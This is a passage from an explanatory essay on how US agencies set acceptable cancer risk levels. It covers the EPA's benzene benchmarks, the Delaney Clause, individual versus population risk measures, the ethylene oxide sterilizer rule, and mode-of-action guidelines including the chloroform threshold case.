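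The EPA proposed four approaches in 1988 and combined several of them in its final rule of September 1989. Under the rule, the agency would generally accept the risk from a type of plant if few or no people faced a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 and as many as possible faced a risk below 1 in a million. It called these figures "presumptive benchmarks" because it would also consider other health information and could depart from them in a particular case. Officials nicknamed the policy the "fuzzy bright line".

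For an air pollutant with a unit risk of 1.5 in a million, the upper benchmark corresponds to about 67 micrograms per cubic metre and the lower one to about 0.67. The EPA would first ask whether anyone was breathing more than the higher concentration. It would then consider how many more people it could bring below the lower one, given cost, technology and the uncertainty of the estimates.

This gave "ample margin of safety" a practical meaning for a pollutant without a threshold. With no harmless dose to measure from, the EPA started from a dose whose risk it had decided to accept, and the margin was whatever further reduction it thought worthwhile.

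In 1990 Congress told the EPA to set technology-based standards for hazardous air pollutants first, then apply the benzene rule's criteria to the remaining risk. It also allowed the agency to remove a category of plants from the regulated list if no plant in it exposed anyone to a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in a million.

### The Delaney Clause and trivial risks

The Delaney Clause gave agencies much less discretion. In the 1980s the FDA argued that it could approve a carcinogenic additive if the risk was small enough. It had already been tolerant in practice. Travis and colleagues found 11 decisions between 1980 and 1985 on carcinogens that could migrate into food, for example from packaging. The FDA set standards in all 11 cases but did not require anyone to reduce the existing risk.

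The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *Public Citizen v. Young*, in the same year as the vinyl chloride case. The FDA had approved two colour additives that caused cancer in animals, because it estimated that the risk to people was trivial. The court accepted that the risks were tiny but read the clause literally and refused to make an exception.

The same court therefore allowed some cancer risk under one law and none under the other, because the laws were worded differently. The Clean Air Act required the Administrator to judge what level was safe, so he could decide that a small risk was safe enough. The Delaney Clause did not allow that judgment because it declared every carcinogenic additive unsafe.

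This also explains why the FDA could use a risk of 1 in a million for cattle drugs but not for food colours. The DES proviso required the agency to approve a test, so it could choose one that would not detect, or not count, a very small residue. The clause gave the agency no similar discretion for colours.

Pesticides fell under both kinds of rule. As the food-law scholar Merrill explains, the government could permit a pesticide's residue on raw crops even if the pesticide was found to cause cancer. But the Delaney Clause applied to processed food if the residue exceeded the amount permitted on the raw crop. A residue could therefore be legal on fresh tomatoes but illegal in tomato paste, because removing the water had concentrated it. The EPA, which sets pesticide limits, tried to make an exception for residues that posed only a trivial risk. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another federal appeals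 court rejected the exception.

In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and set a single safety standard for raw and processed food. The act defines the standard as a reasonable certainty of no harm. Turner (2011), a lawyer who has written about the FDA since the 1970s, interprets this as allowing a cancer risk of no more than 1 in a million. On Turner's reading, Congress loosened the rule for processed food but tightened it for raw food. The Delaney Clause continued to apply to food and colour additives.

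The old ban had some advantages over a risk limit, since officials did not need to estimate a dose or choose a dose-response curve, and companies could not bargain over the result. But it could remove a pesticide with a negligible cancer risk while leaving a more dangerous one in use, if the latter had not caused tumours in an animal test or did not concentrate during processing. By the 1990s, agencies had about twenty years' experience of estimating small risks, so the original argument that nobody could say which dose was safe was much weaker.

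### A finding or a choice

Scientists can estimate how many people a dose will harm, though not very accurately. Whether that number is acceptable depends on what the exposure is for, who benefits from it and whether the people at risk had any say. Ruckelshaus popularised a distinction between risk assessment, estimating the danger, and risk management, deciding what to do about it, including what level of risk to accept.

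An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that agencies did not keep the two tasks apart. It argued that the choice of a margin of safety is a value judgment, and that assessors were hiding that judgment inside their estimates by making one cautious assumption after another. This is a reasonable complaint about slope factors, which are deliberately high. An official who picks 1 in a million as the acceptable risk may not realise how much caution the estimate already contains. But leaving out the caution would also be a value judgment. For the hypothetical chemical described earlier, the best-fitting curve gave a risk of 1 in 10 million at a low dose, while the same data could not exclude 1 in 6,000. Choosing either figure for a regulation requires deciding which kind of mistake would be worse.

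Hardly anyone claimed outright that science had produced the 1 in a million figure. The D.C. Circuit came closest to treating an acceptable level as a technical matter in 1987, when it asked the EPA for "an expert judgment" based only on the risk to health. But toxicologists have no special expertise in how many cancers a community should accept, and if an activity's benefits do not count, it is hard to see why any avoidable cancer would be acceptable. The FDA had been more candid in 1979, when it said that an agency regulating carcinogens needed "squarely to face the level of risk", which traditional safety factors had allowed officials to avoid. It also admitted that it wanted to keep useful drugs on the market. The 1987 ruling would have barred the EPA from giving that reason when deciding what was safe, yet the EPA used the 1 in a million figure two years later.

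The 1 in a million figure has no scientific basis, but that is a weak objection because no other acceptable risk level, including zero, has one either. Who chose the figure and whether it suits the purpose matter more. Kelly thought the decision belonged to the people exposed or their health officials. Some members of Congress wanted to write numbers into the law themselves, to limit the agencies' discretion. New Jersey had passed such a law in the 1980s, and the main clean air bills of 1989 contained numerical limits on the risk from factories.

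Rosenthal and colleagues were not convinced that the country needed one acceptable level of risk for every situation. A fixed number would give legislators more control and make decisions more consistent, but it could also lock in a method of estimating risk that scientists later abandon. Mank (1994), in *What Comes after Technology*, preferred a flexible range set by Congress, with more participation by local residents. He thought the 1990 law still gave the EPA only vague guidance on health, much like the law it replaced. Mank's proposal would at least make elected officials responsible for the choice of range, but the EPA would still have to decide which estimate of the risk to compare with it.

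## 1976 to 2026: Counting risk by the most exposed person or by expected cases

Once an agency has chosen an acceptable level of risk, it still has to decide whose risk to compare with that level. It can look at the person who breathes the most of a pollutant, or it can add up everyone's risks to estimate the number of cancers. The same plant can look dangerous by one measure and harmless by the other.

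### The two measures

Maximum individual risk is the excess lifetime risk of the most exposed person:

maximum individual risk = unit risk × highest concentration

Population incidence is the expected number of cancer cases a year among everyone exposed. An assessor estimates each person's lifetime risk, adds up the results and divides by the assumed lifetime of 70 years:

yearly incidence = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) ÷ 70

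Here R₁ is the first person's lifetime risk and N is the number of people exposed.

The EPA's 1976 estimate for vinyl chloride, up to 20 cancer cases per year of exposure, was a count of expected cases in the exposed population. EPA staff later wrote that the agency had considered such early figures too uncertain to use in setting the standard. In 1979 the EPA developed the Human Exposure Model, which estimated concentrations around a plant and combined them with the number of people living there. When the EPA proposed its first benzene standards, from 1980 onwards, it included estimates of both the risk to the most exposed person and the expected number of cases.

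A national study that the EPA updated in 1990 also used both measures. It estimated that toxic air pollutants caused 1,700 to 2,700 cancers a year, about 40% from factories and other fixed sources and the rest from vehicles. The maximum individual risk was above 1 in 1,000 at several locations. Spread over about 250 million Americans, the yearly cases imply an average lifetime risk of 5 to 8 in 10,000. That is several times the benzene rule's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, but the EPA applies the benchmark to one type of plant at a time, so it does not limit a person's total risk.

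### Two plants under the 1988 proposals

Suppose two plants emit the same carcinogen. Plant A is in open country and has 50 neighbours, each with a lifetime risk of 5 in 10,000. Plant B is in a large city, where 5 million people each have a lifetime risk of 8 in a million.

At Plant A, 50 people each face a lifetime risk of 5 in 10,000, which gives 0.025 expected cases and a 97.5% chance that nobody gets cancer from the plant. At Plant B, 5 million people each face a lifetime risk of 8 in a million, which gives 40 expected cases, or about 0.57 a year. A neighbour of Plant A faces about 60 times the risk of someone near Plant B, but Plant B is expected to cause 1,600 times as many cancers.

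After the 1987 vinyl chloride ruling, the EPA had to say what risk from benzene was acceptable. The Administrator preferred to judge each case on all the health information. According to EPA staff, the agency decided to publish this approach and three alternatives for comment in 1988, "framing the debate". The alternatives were fixed limits, one on population incidence and two on individual risk.

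| 1988 approach | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge case by case | depends on the judgment | depends on the judgment |
| At most one case a year | passes (0.0004) | passes (0.57) |
| Maximum individual risk of 1 in 10,000 | fails | passes |
| Maximum individual risk of 1 in a million | fails | fails |

A limit of one case a year gives almost no protection to a small community. If Plant A gave all 50 of its neighbours cancer over 70 years, it would cause 0.71 cases a year and still pass. The result also depends on how many plants the EPA counts together. Two plants like B would cause 1.14 cases a year and fail, although neither would be more dangerous than B alone.

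The 1 in 10,000 limit has the opposite weakness. If 5 million people each faced a risk just under the limit, the plant would cause about 500 cancers over a lifetime, or seven a year, and the EPA would have no reason to act. The limit of 1 in a million avoids both problems, but some industries might be able to meet it only by closing.

These gaps help explain why the final 1989 rule combined several considerations. EPA staff recall that during the comment period people also became more interested in how risk was distributed, such as how many people faced a risk above 1 in 10,000 and how many faced a risk above 1 in a million. Neither the highest individual risk nor the total number of cases shows this.

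Under the final rule's two benchmarks, Plant A's risks would likely be unacceptable unless the EPA decided that 50 people were "few" enough to overlook. Plant B's risks would be acceptable, but the agency would then look for affordable ways to bring more people's risk below 1 in a million. Cutting Plant B's emissions by seven-eighths would lower the risk to that level for all 5 million people and prevent 35 of the 40 expected cancers.

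### Adding up very small risks

The estimate of 40 cancers at Plant B depends heavily on the linear no-threshold model, because nobody has observed a risk as small as 8 in a million.

Suppose the estimated risk at Plant A is correct. The concentration around Plant B is about 60 times lower, and a linear model predicts 40 cancers there over a lifetime. If risk rises with the square of the dose, Plant B causes about 0.6 cancers instead. If the carcinogen has a threshold between the two concentrations, Plant B causes none. Plant A's figure is the same in all three cases. It could also be wrong, since it too is extrapolated, but the extrapolation is shorter.

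When risk is proportional to dose, the number of cases depends on the total dose, however it is distributed. An assessor can therefore estimate cases by adding up everyone's exposure and multiplying the total by the slope of the dose-response line. In radiation protection this total is called the collective dose and is measured in person-sieverts. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that allows for how harmful each type of radiation is. Linus Pauling's 1957 estimate of leukaemia deaths from bomb tests was a calculation of this kind.

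In its 2007 recommendations, the International Commission on Radiological Protection considered collective dose useful for comparing technologies or ways of protecting workers. But it said that calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations "is not reasonable and should be avoided", because the total hides large biological and statistical uncertainties. It also advised assessors to state the range of doses and the period that a total covers, so that they do not add up tiny doses across whole continents and centuries.

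By one estimate, fallout from past atmospheric bomb tests still delivers about 30,000 person-sieverts a year to the world's population. At a typical risk of 5% per sievert, that means 1,500 deaths a year. Yet the average person receives only about 4 millionths of a sievert from it annually, several hundred times less than from natural radiation.

Critics of collective dose argue that a hundred aspirin tablets might kill one person, but nobody expects one death when a hundred people take one tablet each. The analogy holds only if radiation and other carcinogens have a threshold, as aspirin poisoning does, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

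The Commission's point about uncertainty is stronger. An error in the slope affects everyone's estimated risk in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out in a larger population the way individual errors tend to in a larger opinion poll. If the true slope at low doses is a tenth of the assumed one, the estimate for Plant B is ten times too high whether it has 5,000 neighbours or 5 million.

Small risks also add up across people and chemicals. If 330 million Americans each faced a risk of 1 in a million from one chemical, the linear model would predict 330 cancers over a lifetime, or almost five a year. A person exposed to 100 such chemicals would have a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. An agency that dismissed each one as trivial would never count the total. It seems better to report the expected number of cases along with the range of doses it comes from, so that readers can see how much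 of it depends on extrapolation.

### Finding the most exposed person

The most exposed person is often hypothetical. The EPA traditionally assumed that this person breathed outdoor air day and night for 70 years at the point of highest concentration outside the plant's boundary.

Few people live at one address for 70 years, so assuming that they do overstates the risk to most residents. Moving has less effect on the expected number of cases in the population, because another family usually moves in and breathes the same air. If risk rises linearly with dose, two people who each live there for 35 years have the same total risk as one person who lives there for 70.

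Where the agency lacked information about real plants, it often studied a "model plant" and applied the results to the whole industry. EPA staff acknowledged that this tended to overestimate exposure, and that companies often complained about it. After the 1990 amendments they planned to work in three stages:

- A rough screening would use little more than the emission rate, the height of the chimney and the distance to the plant's boundary.
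- Plants that did not pass would supply details such as the width of the chimney and the speed and temperature of the gas.
- If necessary, a full study would add local weather, the exact position of each source and the timing of emissions.

The staff expected estimates to fall, sometimes tenfold or more, as companies supplied more data. This gives companies a reason to supply data, at least when they expect the data to be favourable.

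They also planned to compare the predicted concentrations with census data on where people live, and to allow for commuting. The law's 1990 test for removing a type of plant from the regulated list refers to "the individual in the population who is most exposed", which suggests a real resident. However, a census-based model that represents a whole neighbourhood by one central point will underestimate the risk in a house between that point and the plant.

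In 1994 a National Research Council committee reviewed the EPA's methods for the same law. The committee worried that some of the agency's estimates were not cautious enough, though companies thought the estimates were too cautious. It wrote in the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* that a screening method must err on the side of caution when data are poor, and it doubted whether the EPA's did. If a rough screening underestimates a plant's risk, nobody will do the more detailed study that would reveal the error. The committee also noted that air-quality models can give concentrations substantially different from measured ones.

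The committee objected to reducing an uncertain risk to one number, or even a range. It suggested that if a threshold was plausible but unproven, assessors could use the no-threshold estimate and tell the decision-maker how a threshold would change it. Its members could not agree whether the EPA should use an estimate of the most likely risk or one unlikely to be too low. They concluded that this was a policy choice.

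### The few and the many

Suppose $10 million would pay for equipment that cuts emissions by 80% at either plant. At Plant A, the equipment would prevent 0.02 cancers over a lifetime, at a cost of $500 million per case. At Plant B, it would prevent 32, at about $310,000 per case. A regulator who wants to prevent as many cancers as possible with a limited budget should spend the money at Plant B.

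The argument for helping Plant A's neighbours first is fairness. They bear a risk of 5 in 10,000 so that other people can have the plant's products, and most of them probably never agreed to it. They may be unable to move, since the plant could have lowered the value of their homes. Their small number makes them easy to ignore but doesn't reduce the risk each of them faces.

But fairness does not always favour the smaller group. Each of the 40 people who get cancer from Plant B loses as much as a victim of Plant A would. Nobody can identify them in advance, and usually nobody can identify them afterwards either, because cancers caused by the plant look like any others.

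Companies can also meet a limit on either measure without making the public safer. With a taller chimney, Plant A might expose 5,000 people, each to a risk of 5 in a million. It would then meet the 1 in 10,000 limit, but the expected number of cancers would still be 0.025. A company facing a limit on total cases could move its plant to a thinly populated area and expose the few people there to a much higher risk.

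The best argument for using both measures is that a limit on individual risk prevents an agency from sacrificing a small community to save money, while the expected number of cases helps it decide where to spend money once everyone is below that limit. Travis and colleagues found that agencies had been doing something similar before 1989.

### Ethylene oxide

Companies use ethylene oxide gas to sterilize about half the medical devices in the United States, including many that heat or moisture would damage. Long-term exposure raises the risk of breast cancer and lymphoma. The EPA set technology-based limits for commercial sterilizers in 1994. In 2006 it reviewed the remaining risk, as the law required, and found that the existing limits provided an ample margin of safety.

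In 2016 the EPA published a new estimate of ethylene oxide's potency in its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), the agency's central list of toxicity values. The new estimate was 60 times higher than the old one, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Federal EPA moves to roll back recent limits on ethylene oxide* (2026). A plant's estimated cancer risk could therefore rise from 5 in a million to 300 in a million without any change in its emissions.

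The EPA told communities about the higher estimates in 2022. It identified 23 sterilizers that posed a risk to people nearby, according to the Associated Press article *EPA moves to weaken pollution limits on chemical used to sterilize medical equipment* (2026). In April 2024, the agency issued a rule that set stricter limits for the country's nearly 90 commercial sterilizers and was intended to cut their emissions by about 90%. On the linear model, that cut would reduce both individual risk and expected cases by about the same proportion.

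More than 14 million people live within five miles of a facility that emits ethylene oxide, according to a map by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group (described in Mulkey, 2026, *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*). If their average lifetime cancer risk from the gas were 1 in a million, the expected number of cancer cases would be 0.2 a year, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be two a year.

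In March 2026 the EPA proposed withdrawing much of the rule, which it expects would save companies about $630 million over 20 years, or roughly $32 million a year. If preventing a cancer case is worth $10 million, an arbitrary figure, the parts it wants to withdraw would have to prevent about three cases a year to justify their cost. Even if all 14 million people lived near plants covered by the rule, their average lifetime risk would have to fall by about 1.6 in 100,000. The rule is therefore easier to defend as protection for the most exposed neighbours. The EPA made that argument in 2023, when it described the goal of the law's risk review as protecting "the most exposed and susceptible populations".

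#### Whether the EPA may review a risk twice

According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026), the EPA gives two independent reasons for withdrawing the risk-based limits, one legal and one concerning the 2016 potency value.

The legal question is whether the EPA can review the risk from the same type of plant more than once. In 2024 the agency argued that nothing in the Clean Air Act prohibited this. Its proposed rule, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), takes the opposite view. Congress required a review of the available technology at least every eight years but a review of the remaining risk only once, within eight years of the original standards. The EPA reasons that Congress would have asked for repeated risk reviews if it had wanted them. The agency adds that optional reviews would leave companies and the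 public without a settled answer.

The contrast between the two kinds of review is a good argument. The deadline is a weaker one, because the EPA finished its 2006 review twelve years after the original standards and still treats that review as valid. In 2006 the agency also refused to allow for future changes, such as new homes near a plant, saying it could revisit any rule if it had enough evidence. It now says this remark referred to technology reviews.

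If the EPA is right, a single review settles whether an industry is safe, even if scientists later find that its pollutant is much more dangerous. The agency says it can respond through technology reviews by accepting a higher cost per ton removed when a pollutant is especially harmful. But it would then be considering cost from the start, whereas the 1987 ruling required it to decide what was safe first. The question also affects other industries, because in 2024 the agency carried out second risk reviews for makers of synthetic organic chemicals and certain polymers and resins.

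#### How potent the gas is

The EPA's scientific argument is that the 2016 value, which comes from studies of exposed people, is too uncertain to use. The argument relies partly on a 2019 agency memo that examined two choices behind the value. Several dose-response curves fitted the lymphoid cancer data well, and choosing another could have lowered the estimate by a factor of up to two. Using the central statistical estimate instead of the upper limit could have lowered it by a factor of up to three. Together, the two changes could have lowered it by a factor of up to five.

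A factor of five can decide whether a plant's risk is acceptable. The plant with a risk of 3 in 10,000 on the 2016 value would have a risk of 6 in 100,000 on the lower one, which is below the 1 in 10,000 benchmark but still 12 times the old estimate. EPA also ordinarily uses an upper limit for carcinogens, so if that disqualifies the value for ethylene oxide, it should disqualify many others.

Another reason the agency gives for doubt is that people also receive ethylene oxide from their own bodies and from tobacco smoke, in amounts nobody knows exactly. This does not clearly make the risk from a plant smaller, because if the body's own ethylene oxide already causes some cancers, Crump and colleagues' argument about background cancers would support a straight-line relationship between the extra dose and risk. EPA also cites two 2025 studies of exposed workers and says new information could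 plausibly change its view, but does not say in which direction.

Texas regulators have produced a rival value, which industry groups wanted the EPA to use. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected their challenge in *Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA*, finding that they had not shown that the EPA acted arbitrarily in using its own value. The ruling does not prove that the EPA's value is correct, and the agency can still change it if it can justify doing so.

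California has taken the opposite position. *Calif. steps up chemical reviews amid EPA program demise* (Borst 2026) reports that state officials released a draft cancer value for ethylene oxide on 14 May 2026. Kris Thayer, who heads the state office responsible, called it "very similar" to the EPA's 2016 value. Thayer ran the EPA's IRIS programme from 2017 to 2025, so her office is not entirely independent of the EPA, though she took over the programme after the EPA had published the value. In its 2006 review, the EPA had relied on a California estimate, which it then considered the best available.

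#### What would change, and when

The proposal would loosen some limits. Sterilized products release leftover gas in aeration rooms. The risk-based limit requires existing aeration vents at plants using at least 30 tons of the gas a year to cut emissions by 99.9%. Without that limit, the requirement would be 99.6%, so these vents could release four times as much gas.

In a fact sheet, EPA (2026) calls the 2024 standards "unfeasible and unattainable". That is hard to accept for aeration vents, since half of facilities already achieve a 99.9% reduction, according to the agency's own proposal. Other limits may be harder to meet, including a 99.99% reduction from sterilization chambers at the largest plants. The EPA would also let plants either monitor their emissions continuously or test their equipment once a year and track measurements such as temperature between tests.

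In July 2025 President Trump exempted 41 facilities from the 2024 rule for two years beyond its original deadlines in 2026 and 2027, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Lawsuits by industry and environmental groups are on hold while the EPA reconsiders the rule. The agency accepted comments until 15 May 2026, according to PRIA (2026), a service that tracks federal rules. The EPA's page on the rule still lists the change as a proposal.

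### Air data without cancer estimates

For more than two decades, the EPA also published estimates of cancer risk from air pollution across the country, with a map that let people look up their own area. The Union of Concerned Scientists used this information when it mapped sterilizers.

The latest release, covering 2021, came out in April 2026 after a year's delay. For the first time in nearly 25 years, it included no cancer risks, only emissions and concentrations, according to *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (2026) by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. The Federation says the EPA gave no public explanation.

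In principle, anyone can replace the missing estimates by multiplying each carcinogen's concentration at a location by its unit risk and adding up the results. But the files cover nearly 200 pollutants at more than 8 million locations, so this could require up to 1.6 billion multiplications, which is feasible for a researcher with the right software but not for most people living near a plant.

The user also has to choose the unit risks. For ethylene oxide, the same air data could give a risk five times as high with the 2016 value as with the lowest alternative in the EPA's 2019 memo.

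## 1983 to 2005: Mode of action and the EPA's partial return to thresholds

Calculating a unit risk means assuming that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose, whatever the chemical. From the 1980s onwards, the EPA looked for a principled way to decide when evidence about a particular chemical justified a different curve. It accepted a threshold for at least one carcinogen, chloroform, which made it possible again to set a safe level with an ordinary safety margin.

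### The Red Book

In 1983 the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book. It divided the assessment of a chemical into four steps:

- Hazard identification: can the chemical cause cancer at all?
- Dose-response assessment: how does the probability of cancer change with the dose?
- Exposure assessment: who comes into contact with the chemical, how much do they receive, and for how long?
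- Risk characterization: what risk do the other answers imply, and how uncertain is it?

For an air pollutant, assessors estimate the unit risk in the second step and the concentrations around a plant in the third. In the fourth, they multiply the two and explain how far to trust the result.

The committee wanted agencies to keep these steps separate from risk management, which also involved the law, costs and politics. The EPA adopted this division in its 1986 guidelines and promised to assess risks "independently from considerations of the consequences of regulatory action".

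The two jobs cannot be kept entirely apart, because an assessor faces questions science cannot yet answer, such as the shape of the curve at low doses. Someone has to pick an assumption, and the choice affects how strict the regulation will be. The Red Book committee accepted this, writing that risk assessment "must always include policy, as well as science". It recommended that agencies choose their assumptions in advance, publish them, and say which parts were science and which were policy. It defined a default as the option that, as a matter of policy, seems "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary".

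Published defaults made it harder for officials to choose a model to justify a regulation they already wanted. They also let companies predict how the agency would treat a chemical. The committee thought that guidelines should still allow for new evidence, but an agency that departs from its defaults too easily loses both advantages.

### The linear default of 1986

The EPA's 1986 guidelines replaced its interim ones of 1976. When assessors lacked adequate information about how a chemical caused cancer, they were to use the linearized multistage model, which takes the steepest low-dose slope that the tumour data allow. The EPA cited Crump and colleagues' argument about background cancers, along with advice from the White House science office, which preferred linear models when the mechanism was uncertain.

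The EPA admitted that the true risk was unknown and "may be as low as zero". An assessor with good evidence about a chemical's mechanism could use a model other than the linearized multistage model, but in most cases was supposed to present that model's result as well.

In its 1994 review of the EPA's methods, a National Research Council committee found that this default combined two scientific conclusions with a policy judgment. The first conclusion was that the linear model had substantial support from data and theory, and that no rival had enough support to replace it for most carcinogens. The second was that the linear model was more cautious than most of the plausible alternatives. The EPA's policy judgment was that an agency unsure which model is right should choose a cautious one.

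Anyone who wanted to replace the default with a different model had to make the case for it, but the EPA had never said how much evidence would be enough. In practice it seemed to wait until knowledgeable scientists agreed. Its outside advisers, the Science Advisory Board, were hard to satisfy. Trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, causes liver tumours in mice, possibly by making certain structures inside liver cells multiply. Human liver cells may be much less sensitive to this process. In 1987 the board called the explanation "plausible but unproven" and declined to abandon the default. In 1988 the EPA proposed changing its own risk estimate for the most potent dioxin. The board shared the agency's doubts about the linearized multistage model but found no scientific basis for a new figure.

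By 1994 the EPA had inhalation unit risks for 38 of the 189 hazardous air pollutants listed in the Clean Air Act, all derived with the linearized multistage model.

### How to test a mode of action

The EPA spent the next decade working out what evidence would justify departing from the default. It proposed new guidelines in 1996, used a revised draft from 1999 as interim guidance, and published the final version in 2005. The full text appears in EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005).

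The method centres on the chemical's mode of action, the sequence of key events from its first contact with a cell to a tumour. A key event is an observable step that is necessary to the process, or a biological marker of such a step. The EPA does not expect an explanation of every molecular detail.

An assessor first proposes a sequence of key events for each type of tumour and defines each event clearly enough for other laboratories to measure it. For example, a chemical might kill liver cells, the surviving cells might divide to replace them, and some of the new cells might become cancerous.

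The assessor then checks whether the doses and timing fit the proposed mode of action. If the chemical causes liver tumours at 2 mg/kg a day but kills liver cells only above 5 mg/kg, cell death cannot explain the tumours at the lower dose. Cell death also cannot explain the tumours if it starts only after they appear.

A good fit is still weak evidence, because almost any effect of a chemical increases with the dose, including harmless effects unrelated to cancer. The EPA gives much more weight to experiments that interrupt the sequence, for example by showing that blocking the cell death also prevents the tumours. Agreement between different kinds of experiment adds much more support than repeating the same one. The assessor also has to consider whether the chemical could be causing the same tumours in some other way.

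If the explanation holds up in animals, the assessor asks whether the same events could happen in people, including children and others who might be unusually sensitive, such as people with an existing hormonal imbalance. The usual level of human exposure does not matter at this stage, because the question is whether the process can occur in humans at all.

The assessor chooses how to extrapolate to low doses only after this. Evidence about key events helps because tumour counts provide little information at those doses. The 1994 National Academies committee hoped that measuring precancerous changes would extend the observable range about tenfold, to a risk of perhaps 1 in 1,000. That is still a thousand times higher than 1 in a million, so extrapolating the rest of the way depends on whether the biological explanation is right.

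### Kidney tumours in male rats

Several common chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats, including unleaded gasoline, the moth repellent 1,4-dichlorobenzene, and d-limonene, which gives oranges their smell. They do not cause these tumours in female rats or in other species. Researchers studied the mechanism extensively because some of these products were economically important.

The male rat's liver makes a protein called alpha-2u-globulin, which travels in the blood to the kidneys. The chemicals, or substances the body makes from them, bind to the protein, and the bound protein builds up in the kidney as droplets. Kidney cells die, the tissue grows back, and some animals develop tumours. Female rats have much less of the protein, and researchers have not detected it in people.

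In 1991 the EPA concluded that kidney tumours caused only by this process should not count as evidence of a cancer risk to humans. A chemical had to meet all of the agency's specific criteria for its tumours to be discounted, and it could still count as a carcinogen if it also caused cancer in some other way. The Science Advisory Board endorsed the policy, and most scientists in the field supported it.

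The EPA disregarded the tumours at the hazard identification step, so it did not need to estimate how many would occur at a low dose. Its decision therefore did not establish a threshold.

In 1992 the toxicologist Ronald Melnick proposed that the protein might instead simply carry the chemicals to the kidney, where they release toxic products. The droplets would then be a sign of the damage, not its cause. People have other proteins that might carry the same chemicals, so they would not necessarily be safe just because they lack alpha-2u-globulin.

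Comparing male and female rats cannot show which explanation is right, because animals with little of the protein should develop few tumours under either explanation. Melnick's objection does not refute the EPA's conclusion, but it shows why considering other possible modes of action is usually the hardest part of the method, since nobody can list every alternative.

### Chloroform and the zero goal

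Chlorine added to drinking water to kill microbes also produces small amounts of chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to set its health goal for such a contaminant, separate from the enforceable limit, at a level with no "known or anticipated" harm and an adequate margin of safety. In 1994 the EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because it had no data pointing to a threshold.

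Evidence then accumulated that chloroform causes tumours by killing cells. The surviving cells divide rapidly to replace the dead ones, which leaves less time to repair errors in their DNA and multiplies any cells that are already abnormal. A dose too small to kill cells should not start this process. Even a tiny dose of a chemical that damages DNA directly, however, might alter a gene in some cell.

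A panel of experts, working with the EPA's support, concluded that chloroform was likely to cause cancer in people above a certain range of doses but unlikely to do so below it. The EPA agreed in March 1998. To protect against cancer, it calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion (ppb), with a thousandfold margin below the highest dose that animal studies implied was safe. Because chloroform can damage the liver at lower doses, the agency proposed a goal of 300 ppb instead.

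In December 1998, however, the EPA set the goal at zero again. It still called the science behind a nonlinear approach "well founded", but said it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-held policy. The chlorine industry sued the agency over the decision.

On the day of the oral argument in February 2000, the EPA released a draft report in which the board called a nonlinear approach "scientifically reasonable". The agency then told the court that it no longer wished to defend the zero goal. The judges ruled anyway, partly because the EPA had not promised to adopt a goal above zero.

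The D.C. Circuit's *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A* (2000) struck down the zero goal. Congress had required the agency to use the "best available" peer-reviewed science, and the court found that the EPA had openly acted against its own scientific conclusions. It rejected each of the agency's defences:

- **Precedent.** The EPA argued that a goal above zero would be a major change. The court replied that only the result was new, since the agency's proposed guidelines already dropped the linear default when the evidence was good enough.
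- **Waiting for advisers.** Later evidence might always contradict today's, the court said, and "available" does not mean available in the future.
- **Uncertainty about exposure.** The EPA had assumed that people get 80% of their chloroform from drinking water. If the true share was 20%, the goal should be about 70 ppb. The court thought this might justify choosing 70 ppb, but not zero.
- **No practical effect.** The enforceable limit, 100 ppb for chloroform and three related chemicals together, would stay the same. But the EPA had set clean-up targets for chloroform as low as 6 ppb at polluted sites, on the assumption that every dose carried some risk, so companies had reason to care about the goal.

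The EPA then removed the zero goal from its regulations.

Accepting a threshold for chloroform raised the acceptable clean-up concentration 50 to 100 times, from 6 ppb to between 300 and 600 ppb. Using the linear model, the EPA had calculated that 6 ppb carried a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. If that model was right after all, 300 ppb would carry a risk of 1 in 20,000, and 600 ppb a risk of 1 in 10,000. Both are within the range the agency tolerates at waste sites, so even if the EPA was wrong about the threshold, the risk would not have been extraordinary by its own standards.

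The court wrote as if a nonlinear curve always has a threshold. The EPA's guidelines distinguish the two, and the expert panel had said only that cancer was "unlikely" at low doses. The difference probably did not matter in this case, because the statute requires a level at which the agency neither knows of nor anticipates any harm, rather than proof that a dose is harmless.

With a threshold, the EPA could set a safe level for chloroform without deciding how many cancers to accept, a decision the same court had required for vinyl chloride in 1987. But the ruling gave other companies limited help. The industry had not challenged the linear default, and the EPA lost because it had already accepted the evidence against applying that default to chloroform. The court did not say how much evidence would require the agency to abandon the default in another case. The decision also depended on the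 wording of the Safe Drinking Water Act, so it did not settle what the EPA must do under the Clean Air Act.

### The 2005 guidelines

The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments had required the EPA to publish revised guidelines, or explain why it was not following the National Research Council's recommendations, before setting standards for the risk that remained after technology-based controls.

Under the 2005 guidelines, an assessor first fits a curve to the observed tumour data. The point of departure is usually the lower 95% confidence limit on the lowest dose the data can support. The EPA also wants the central estimate, so officials can see how much of the result comes from statistical caution. This step is much the same for every carcinogen.

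What happens next depends on the mode of action. The table follows a flow chart in the EPA guidelines:

| What the evidence shows | How the assessor treats low doses |
|---|---|
| No mode of action has enough support | Straight line to zero |
| The chemical causes mutations | Straight line, with extra factors for childhood |
| Another mode that is linear at low doses | Straight line |
| A nonlinear mode that could occur in humans | Model based on the mode of action, or a safe dose calculated with uncertainty factors |
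| A mode that cannot occur in humans | No further analysis of those tumours |

Chloroform belongs in the fourth row and the rat kidney tumours in the last. If scientists disagree and several approaches have good biological support, the assessor may present more than one result.

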